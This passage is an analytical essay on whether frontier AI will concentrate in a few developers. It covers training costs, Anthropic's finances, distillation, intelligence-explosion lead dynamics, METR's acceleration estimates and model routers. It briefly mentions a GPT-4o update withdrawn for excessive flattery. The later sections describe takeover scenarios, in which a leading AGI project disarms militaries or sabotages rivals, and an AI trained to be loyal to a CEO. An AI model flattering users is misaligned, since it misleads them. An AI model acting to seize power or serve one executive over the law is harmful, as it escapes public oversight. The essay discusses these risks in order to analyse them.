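Anthropic's contracts suggest the opposite. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annual revenue at the second-quarter pace. Much of that capacity will serve customers, so it would normally count as a running cost. But Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, so those payments are more like part of F. A developer that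 has already committed the money has good reason to keep selling even at very low prices, and a newcomer would have to compete with those prices.

Anthropic can bear this for a while. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. That would cover about fifteen months of those five deals with no revenue. Few newcomers could do that. If staying at the frontier came to cost every developer $50 billion a year, customers would have to spend $800 billion a year to support four of them, more than seven times what Anthropic and OpenAI were taking in together in the third quarter.

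### Advantages that come with size

Korinek and Vipra see several other forces that favour large developers. One is economies of scope, meaning it costs less to supply several products together than separately. The same model can plan a holiday, correct an essay and find a bug, and adapting it to a new industry costs far less than training it. A developer that sells to hospitals, law firms and programmers can therefore spread its training cost across all of them. A start-up that serves only hospitals has to either recover its whole training cost from hospitals or rent another developer's model.

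In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) put more weight on user data. The developer of the first product in a market uses records of what customers ask for to improve it, which attracts more customers and produces more records. The professors expect that in some fields, and perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models (large general models that others build on) will emerge for each type of application.

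Korinek and Vipra are more cautious about data. Unlike a Facebook user, a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger joins. They also don't think user data is the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a firm that is behind can catch up if the value of additional data falls fast enough. Other kinds of data may be a bigger problem for newcomers. Early developers collected much of the web for free, but by 2024 some 79 per cent of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software, and publishers had begun to charge for their content.

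Skilled staff are also hard to hire away. Researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a new company has to pay them extra to move. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that rising costs were an important reason for all three deals, which would make them early signs of consolidation in the industry.

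The most disputed advantage is vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of the supply chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains models and sells applications. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that such companies will use their power over chips and cloud computing to favour their own models. A developer with a free open-weight model would still have to rent computers from them to serve many customers.

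Google, Amazon and Microsoft all resell Claude, and Google is also Anthropic's investor, supplier and rival, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees partnerships between big companies and independent developers as a sensible division of labour, in which the big companies supply money and computers and the developers supply the ideas. Most developers deal with several big companies at once. He argues that without these partnerships, it would be harder to enter the market.

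Anthropic's contracts mostly support Barnett's argument. It has computing deals with eight named companies and uses four families of chips, so no single supplier could easily shut it down. But Anthropic was already a large customer when it signed most of these deals. A promising company that none of the giants wants as a partner would have much less bargaining power, so Barnett's argument applies less well to it.

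### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib, who wrote after most of this literature was published, think it does not account for how AI changed around the end of 2024. They argue that training costs are small compared with the size of the market, that the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, and that user data no longer matters much.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the fixed cost of training a model is a small part of its business. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion. Running the models for all of ChatGPT's users cost roughly $5 billion a year, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

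Anthropic's newer accounts show the opposite proportions. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Part of the difference is that Goldstein and Salib count the cost of a single training run, while Anthropic's figure also includes experiments and its staff's own use of Claude. The broader figure is more relevant to the entry rule, because a developer that stopped doing research would soon have no frontier model to sell. So fixed costs are not small relative to the market today, although at Anthropic they have been shrinking relative to revenue.

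Their second claim is that fast following makes economic sense, because a developer that waits can match the frontier for much less. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. They point out that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a rival could have built a second railway a few years after the first for a fraction of the price.

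However, a few years is a long time in AI. They also claim that matching the frontier is cheap after only six months, but at their own rate, a model that cost $10 billion would still cost about $5.9 billion to match by then. Few companies could raise that much. The cost would take two years to fall to $1.25 billion.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 cost. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and a cost that halves every eight months would fall to about a sixth in that time. The rest of the gap could reflect DeepSeek's skill, but the $5 million also leaves out the research done before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that the research is now done and anyone can build a model like V3 for that price. That is true because DeepSeek published its methods. The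 leading developers used to publish theirs too, but competition has made them far more secretive.

Their argument from scaling laws, the observed relationship between computing power and a model's performance, is stronger. Performance improves slowly as computing power rises, so a model slightly worse than the best can cost far less. Recent evidence also suggests that followers keep up. The best open-weight models are still only about four months behind the frontier, although frontier spending has grown enormously since 2024.

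One possible explanation for the followers' success is that they copy the leaders. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, and so get some of the benefit of the rival's research for the price of a subscription. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The leaders can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, or keeping their best model off the market for a few months. If distillation accounts for most of the followers' success, the leaders have some control over how closely others follow them. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much distillation takes place.

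The followers also need funding. If several companies give away similar models, the price falls to roughly the cost of running them, and none can recover even a modest training cost from sales. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it makes its money from advertising. Other sponsors might be chip companies that want more sales, or governments. These sponsors may keep paying for years, but cheap competition then depends on a few wealthy backers, who could change their minds.

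Despite their title, Goldstein and Salib don't predict a large number of frontier AI firms. They count roughly four and think that number may be close to ideal. They rely on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they can't profit from their improvements. In Goldstein and Salib's account, the leaders earn high profits for a few months until followers catch up, and then have to release something better. This is a fairly good argument against one permanent monopolist, but it is compatible with four companies doing most of the frontier work indefinitely.

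### Does user data still matter?

Their third claim concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Engineers give the model a maths problem with a known answer, or a broken program and a test that the repaired version must pass. This training depends mainly on good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, which a company can create without any customers. Relying too much on users' reactions can also do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

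Narechania and Sitaraman list reinforcement learning among the techniques that make user data more valuable. The two sides disagree about where the feedback for this training comes from. If it can come from tests that engineers write, a newcomer can hire engineers, but if the best feedback comes from real work, the company with the most customers has the most of it.

AI agents make the second possibility more likely than it was when models mainly answered questions. An agent that repairs software for a bank leaves a record of each step it took and whether the repair worked. Engineers try to imitate something close to this when they build practice environments, but the real records also cover odd situations the engineers would never think of. Goldstein and Salib consider a similar case, in which a model learns an electrician's job by directing a person over video. They doubt that the volume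 of such data would be the limiting factor, and suggest that the developer might pay electricians to take part.

A customer such as a bank may also refuse to let a supplier learn from its systems, especially if the supplier works for other banks too. Mowshowitz mentions "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model when he discusses the company's weak third quarter, which suggests that some buyers care what happens to their records. There is little public evidence on how much developers gain from agents' work, so the data question remains open.

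### Buyers who need the best model

Fast following limits what the leaders can charge only if customers will accept a model that is a few months old. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, once thought AI might turn out like airlines or solar power, essential but not very profitable. He still thinks that could happen if progress slows and the followers catch up. But in April 2026 he pointed to customers who have an opponent and so can't settle for second best.

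Smith's main example is cybersecurity. If attackers use a very strong model to find weaknesses in a bank's software, the bank needs one at least as strong to find them first. Suppose a successful attack would cost the bank $5 billion, and using a model four months out of date raises the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point. The older model adds $50 million a year to the bank's expected losses, so the bank should be willing to pay up to that much extra each year for the newest one. The attackers can do a similar calculation, and neither side can safely stop buying the newest models. Smith expects the same pattern in financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and some advertising.

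This explains why the newest models can sell for high prices, but it doesn't limit the frontier to one developer. If three companies have models of about the same strength, the bank can bargain with all of them. It might even want two, since different models may find different weaknesses. The effect on the number of developers is indirect. In Sutton's model, when buyers will pay a lot for a small improvement, developers spend more to provide it, and fewer of them can afford to keep up.

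It is hard to tell how much of the market works this way. A hotel that uses AI to answer guests' emails has no opponent and could use last year's model. Still, Anthropic's customers as a group have not moved to cheaper alternatives. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, after allowing for those who had cut back or left. Many of them probably just found more work for AI to do and would have spent more on any good model, but their total spending with Anthropic grew even though they could have chosen cheaper models throughout that year.

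### Who gets the chips

A shortage of computing power can keep one developer from taking the whole market. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve. Even if every customer preferred its product, some would go to OpenAI or Google instead, which helps to keep those companies in business.

The same shortage tends to protect the companies already at the frontier from newcomers as well as from each other. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. A start-up that finished an excellent model tomorrow could face a similar wait for chips on good terms, and its model would have fallen behind by the time they arrived. Otherwise, it could pay more for short-term capacity.

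That protection lasts only as long as the supply contracts do. Anthropic's deal with its rival SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, covers a large supply of Nvidia chips, but either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027.

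## Could the leading developer pull so far ahead that no one catches up?

The economic case for several surviving developers assumes that a follower a few months behind has only a slightly worse product. That is reasonable while AI improves at a steady pace, but in an intelligence explosion, with AI improving AI ever faster, the leader could make years of progress in those few months.

### How the gap would open

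*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a software feedback loop that could start once AI can do nearly all the work of AI research. A developer could run huge numbers of copies of its model as researchers. Their discoveries would make the next model smarter or cheaper to run, which would give the developer more and better researchers, and so on. Because the gains come from software, the loop could continue without new chips.

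The AI workforce could grow very quickly. By one estimate, the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year while the hardware available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so 25 times as many copies could run each year. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI and humans contributed equally to research at the start of a year and these trends continued, AI would contribute about 24 times as much as humans by the end of it.

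In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) applies this loop to competition between companies. The leading developers are only a few months apart today. She sees "a good chance" that if a company leads by that much around the time AI matches people at AI research, it will quickly build AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Competitors could fall that far behind without making any mistakes, because the leader could move far beyond each stage in the few months before they reached it.

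### What three months are worth

Suppose the follower repeats everything the leader does, L months later. Under steady exponential growth, the leader's capability at time t is proportional to e^(gt), where g is the growth rate, and the follower's is proportional to e^(g(t − L)). The ratio between them is

e^(gt) / e^(g(t − L)) = e^(gL)

If the leader and the follower grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead keeps the leader about 1.41 times as capable as the follower for as long as that growth lasts.

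With a strong feedback loop, the growth rate rises as capability rises. In the simplest case the two are proportional, and capability A follows

dA/dt = kA², which gives A = 1/(k(T − t))

Here k is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A year before T, the next doubling takes six months. The one after that takes three months, then six weeks. The ratio of leader to follower is now

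(T − t + L) / (T − t)

For a lag of three months, or 13 weeks, this gives:

| Time left until T | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 |
| 1 week | 14 |

Real growth must fall below this curve before T, because chips, electricity or undiscovered improvements would run out. The lead then depends on how growth slows. If the leader stops improving a month before T, when it is four times as capable as the follower, the follower catches up three months later. If the leader instead keeps growing at the rate it had reached by then, about 2.7-fold a month, the ratio of its capability to the follower's rises from 4 to about 20 and stays there.

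The lead can also widen under a growth formula that doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies both grow as e^(t²), but one is a single time step ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. The lead widens whenever the growth rate keeps rising, though how quickly varies.

These ratios are hard to interpret without a unit. One candidate is effective compute, the amount of computing power that would be needed to produce the same model without any improvement in methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power for training grows 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms multiply this by 3, and that improvements made after the main training run multiply it by another 3. Effective compute would then grow about 40-fold a year, so a developer with a three-month lead would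 have about 2.5 times as much as its rival.

That factor of 2.5 is a fairly small advantage. By the same measure, they put the gap between GPT-2, whose answers were grammatical but essentially meaningless, and GPT-4 at nearly ten million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the leader's advantage is about 6 per cent of that gap. If the lag is L months, the leader's advantage always equals the progress it made in the last L months. With a three-month lag, a developer would need to make about four years of progress in three months to be as far ahead as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, which is 16 times as fast as the industry moved then.

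### Why the loop might fizzle out

A feedback loop can fade instead of accelerating, as MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate with the photocopier. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's staff design the next photocopier a little faster. The effect died out almost at once because each improvement added so little to the next.

Their model of research shows what would make the difference:

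growth rate of A = αS^λA^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose AI does all the research and a doubling of software quality doubles the research effort. S then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The curve in the table shows the extreme case of no diminishing returns, where λ is 1 and β is 0.

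For technology in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, values at which progress from the loop would slow down. They expect higher returns in software, because estimates from several software fields suggest that doubling research effort usually more than doubles performance. Even so, they give the loop only about even odds of producing accelerating progress.

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers and the same number of chips, most would be waiting for experiments to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a similar objection about laboratory science by pointing out that AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing the best experiments and analysing the results. This would help in AI research too. But some ideas may improve results only in a very large model, and testing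 those still takes a very large training run.

If the loop does accelerate, it may produce large gains in efficiency before it reaches a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, and they think models could become much more efficient than the brain.

### Is it happening already?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs. The company also wrote that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor.

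Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. It had a central estimate just below two, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

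The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it let METR use its models for free. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

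The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The acceleration looks fairly solid, but its size is much less certain than the 1.9 estimate implies.

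Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration because the index includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models alone could also be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He also reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

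METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data, a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

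People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, but METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year.

### From faster researchers to a larger lead

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the report and didn't see the unredacted version.

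AI progress comes from both more training compute and better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, any speedup has to come from software. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, software contributes a factor of 9 a year and compute a factor of 4.5, or about 40 combined. Doubling the pace means making that 40-fold progress twice in a year, a factor of about 1,640. Compute still contributes 4.5, so software has to contribute about 365. That is roughly 9 to the power of 2.7, so software must advance about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is within Cotra's initial range of 2.5 to 3.

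Finding software improvements takes experiments as well as labour. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, labour has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about 7 times. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because ideas get harder to find and Anthropic has been using up the easy ones faster. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring would have the same effect.

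Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The match is encouraging, but it relies partly on informal Slack polls, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

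The doubled pace would have only a modest effect on a three-month lead, squaring the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's from about 2.5 to a little over 6. That is still far smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The ratio would stop growing if the new pace held steady, so a runaway lead requires the pace to keep rising.

In Cotra's model, each further speed-up is harder to achieve. To move four times as fast as before on the same growth in compute, Anthropic would need to speed up labour about 37-fold, even without allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. To move 16 times as fast, it would need to speed up labour about 700-fold. An AI workforce that grows 25-fold a year would be 625 times as large after two years, but more workers add less than faster ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that 100 times as many researchers speed up research only about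 30-fold. Two or three years of growth could still plausibly be enough if diminishing returns are mild, but nobody has good evidence yet on how mild they are at this scale.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation is a useful warning of how soon the question could matter, but it doesn't show that a fully automated laboratory would keep accelerating, because the supply of chips and good ideas may not keep up.

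METR studied only Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google are getting the same speed-up a few months later, they stay the same number of months behind. If their speed-up is smaller, they are falling further behind in time as well as in capability.

### How rivals could keep up

A rival could make up for weaker AI with more chips. In Cotra's model, a developer with half the leader's research labour and twice its experiment compute makes software progress at the same pace. So the lead of the developer with the best AI would be most secure if it also had the most computing power, and much less secure if Google had far more.

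Rivals could also learn what the leader knows. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions in METR's report, partly because the missing details could hand out "a roadmap for others to go faster". He said the details were also commercially sensitive. If he is right, a few pages of description could help a competitor catch up sooner. Researchers who change jobs take the same sort of knowledge with them, and redacting reports doesn't prevent that. If AI does more of the research, fewer people may have that knowledge to take.

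Stealing a model's parameters would close the gap more abruptly. A thief who copies the leader's best model gets all the progress built into it, including its skill at AI research, and needs only enough chips to run it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time it reaches its acceleration threshold. Better security against criminals and hostile states also makes a runaway lead more likely.

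Distillation works only if the leader lets people use its model. Anthropic's three unreleased models were stronger than anything on sale, so competitors could not train on their answers. A leader that expected an intelligence explosion would have a strong reason to keep its best models to itself, although it would give up revenue that it might need for chips.

Governments could also step in. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a state can monitor a company on its territory and take it over by force. Other states could threaten war, or withhold chipmaking equipment, unless the leading country shared its model.

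The leader might choose to slow down. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to do so, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. If they all slowed together, their order would stay the same, but each month of lead would mean a smaller gap in capability. If Anthropic slowed alone, its rivals would catch up.

### What earlier transitions suggest

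Robin Hanson's main argument against a single winner comes from history. He counts the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry as times when growth suddenly became much faster. In Overcoming Bias' *History of Transition Inequality*, he argues that each gave its pioneers a smaller advantage than the one before. At most a few thousand early humans seem to have given rise to everyone alive today. When farmers spread into Europe, Africa and Bali, they contributed only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, because the locals learned to farm too. Western Europe had about 18 per cent of the world's people in 1500, and starting the industrial revolution increased its relative number of descendants by a factor of less than 2.5.

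Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity* suggests that the pattern may arise because people have become better at sharing information, which lets others adopt a new way of life rather than die out, and because trade spreads the gains. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone else. For AI, this suggests that Anthropic might not gain much on its American competitors and suppliers, but that the whole group could gain on the rest of the world.

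Hanson also suggests that a pioneer's head start may last for a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double. This is where his argument conflicts most directly with Cotra's, because she assumes that the lag stays about the same in months while progress speeds up. If the lag shrinks in proportion to the time left, so that L = a(T − t), the ratio becomes

(T − t + a(T − t)) / (T − t) = 1 + a

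If the follower is three months behind a year before T, a is 0.25 and the leader stays 1.25 times as capable throughout the curve, so the intelligence explosion would not produce a runaway lead.

The lag would shrink if AI sped up copying as well as invention. A follower could use its own AI, which would also be improving, to work out how the leader's new model was built. But some delays don't shrink when researchers think faster. Companies would still have to order computing capacity many months ahead, and court cases would take as long as before.

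One of Hanson's readers also objected in the comments that people could watch how a neighbour farmed or take a steam engine apart, but that it is very hard to reverse engineer code that never leaves the owner's server. This seems right for a company that keeps its best model internal, but the objection is weaker for one that sells its model to millions of people and employs thousands who could leave.

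Hanson's pattern rests on only four transitions, and he judges success by number of descendants, which is an odd measure of power. Western Europeans gained more in wealth than in descendants, as he acknowledges, and by 1914 European states ruled much of the world. The pattern is a fair reason to doubt that one company will end up with everything, but it is compatible with a small group of industrial leaders dominating everyone else for a century or more.

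In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that inequality between cities, firms and nations has grown within each era, even as the advantage of moving first has shrunk. He imagines a future where most workers are software copies of human brains, and expects that probably no single firm or nation would hold more than a third of the total. A market split equally among three firms would be more concentrated than the 2025 market for business AI, with a score of 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

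### Making a temporary lead permanent

A follower that is always three months behind still reaches every stage eventually. To keep others from catching up, the leader has to use its lead to stop them or to take something they can't get back.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe nonviolent ways a leading developer could keep rivals from catching up. It could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value, file patents on an enormous scale, or use its temporary influence to shape regulation in its favour. In a note, Forethought suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military, or use sabotage or persuasion to prevent rivals from finishing their own systems. Forethought calls these possibilities speculative and says they depend on how fast the explosion is, how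 long it lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. It considers a private company less likely than a government project to reach this position.

Cotra worries that a company could become too useful to restrain. If one developer's AI were far better than the rest, police and armed forces would have to rely on it for protection against misuse of that same AI. If the developer had trained the AI to be loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be employing double agents. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

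Keeping several companies level would avoid this, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. Competitors could then use the leader's AI in their own research, which would reduce the leader's advantage from the feedback loop, but criminals would get the strongest models at the same time. A developer could still run far more copies than its customers could afford, so the rule would narrow the gap most for rivals that already had plenty of chips. Her other proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. This would not narrow the capability gap, but it would limit what the leader could do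 with it. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance. Unless the law gave that body a right to the evidence, it would depend heavily on the company's cooperation, as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, where the company could redact any non-public information from the report.

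## Could AGI take the form of many systems rather than a few?

Many AI systems could together do almost any cognitive job even if no single system could, just as a hospital can treat most illnesses although none of its doctors can. If AGI developed this way, there might be thousands of important systems with thousands of owners. By contrast, a runaway leader or a small group of evenly matched developers would be selling general models, each able to do almost any cognitive job on its own.

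### General ability from specialised parts

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, called his version of this idea comprehensive AI services. People want AI for what it can do, such as translating a letter or designing a spacecraft, and no single job requires every skill. Drexler argued that many systems of limited scope could together cover every task, as long as one of the services was building new services. If no AI existed for designing bridges, for example, a development service could build one on request.

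He pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a region. Software would convert a request into a list of numbers giving its position, then find the nearest service. By 2019 the retailer Alibaba was matching customers to products this way, across billions of items.

Drexler's economic argument rests on the division of labour. A chemical company would gain little by merging its chemistry, accounts and customer service into one job, because knowing one of them rarely helps with the others. Separate AI systems can learn their subjects in parallel, and a system optimised for one job wastes little computation on anything else. Drexler still thought somebody would probably build an AGI agent unless others prevented it, but he expected specialised AI services to come first, so the agent would add less.

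In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind make the argument about price more directly. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and they think it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of that definition. To write a financial report, a coordinating agent might have a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract revenue and profit figures, and a fourth write code to analyse the trends. The coordinator would then combine the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

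Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialized model might still be slightly cheaper. A patchwork of agents would grow quickly only if companies could connect agents from different suppliers cheaply, which is why Tomašev and colleagues emphasize shared communication standards.

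They also argue that single models are too uneven to count as AGI, but some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In spring 2026, METR estimated the limit for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more. As single models become able to do longer tasks, the case for a patchwork depends more on their cost than on their limitations.

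### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose a company pays 2 cents a task for a general model, and a specialized model could do the same work for 1 cent. If the specialized model costs $200,000 to build, it pays for itself after 20 million tasks. Now suppose both prices fall tenfold, which by one estimate takes about a year. The saving shrinks to a tenth of a cent per task, and the company needs 200 million tasks to recover the cost of building the model. A specialized model that hasn't recovered nearly all of its cost in the first year may never do so.

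General models have already replaced many specialised ones. When Drexler wrote, developers used different networks to translate text, recognise faces and play Go, and he thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at all three. He may still be right about what is best, but a single language model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions well enough for most customers. In 2023 Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a finance model whose training text was about half financial. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, beat it on several standard tests of financial language.

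Specialized systems have remained more competitive where the data are very unlike ordinary text, as in predicting protein shapes. A large customer may also repeat a single task often enough to justify a specialized system.

### How a router chooses

A patchwork of systems needs a way to choose a model for each task. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called expert orchestration, in which "judges" score many models on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias. A "router" then uses those scores, along with price and speed, to pick a model for each request, and it may first split a complicated request into steps. Six of the ten authors work at Martian, which builds routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

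A router can predict the best model from the question alone, which means paying for only one answer. It can also send the question to several models and have a judge pick the best reply, which costs more. A cascade is a compromise between the two. It tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one only if the judge rejects the answer. If the cheap model costs 1 cent, the expensive one costs 10, and the judge accepts 70 per cent of the cheap answers, the average cost is

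1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents

This saves 60 per cent compared with always using the expensive model, not counting the cost of the judge. If the judge accepts only 10 per cent of the cheap model's answers, the saving disappears. Quirke and colleagues cite a cascade called FrugalGPT that cut costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality.

Independent tests have been less encouraging. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods on 21 sets of test questions. For one part of the study they used 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

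| How the model is chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| One model for everything, the best available | 68.01 |
| The best router | 71.94 |
| The best model for each set of questions, picked in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A model that got the question right, if any did, picked in hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement over a single model. Routers learned broad differences between models, such as which were good at maths, but often failed to pick the one model that could answer an unusual question. When three or fewer models had the right answer, one of the leading routers picked one of them only about a quarter of the time. Some of the remaining gap may also be due to luck, since one of 20 models will sometimes guess correctly.

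Li and colleagues also tested routing among 13 flagship models, including GPT-5. Several recent methods, among them OpenRouter's commercial router, did no better than the best single model and didn't reliably save money at the same accuracy.

A newer and much smaller test had better results with a simple table that lists which model to use for each type of task. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the table got 262 of 294 items right, compared with 245 for Claude Opus 5, the best single model, and cost 56.7 per cent less. The gain in accuracy only slightly exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but the saving far exceeded it. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router could cut the best model's errors by 54 per cent, or match its quality at 85 per cent lower cost, though no real router comes close to perfect.

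These savings don't necessarily go to small companies with specialist models. One of the task types in the table went to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheaper general model from Google. Developers can also do the routing themselves, as OpenAI did when it built a router into GPT-5. Even a single model can divide labour among its parts. Drexler describes a translation system with thousands of small "expert" networks, all with the same owner, each of which came to specialise in particular features of language during training.

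### A thousand applications, three models

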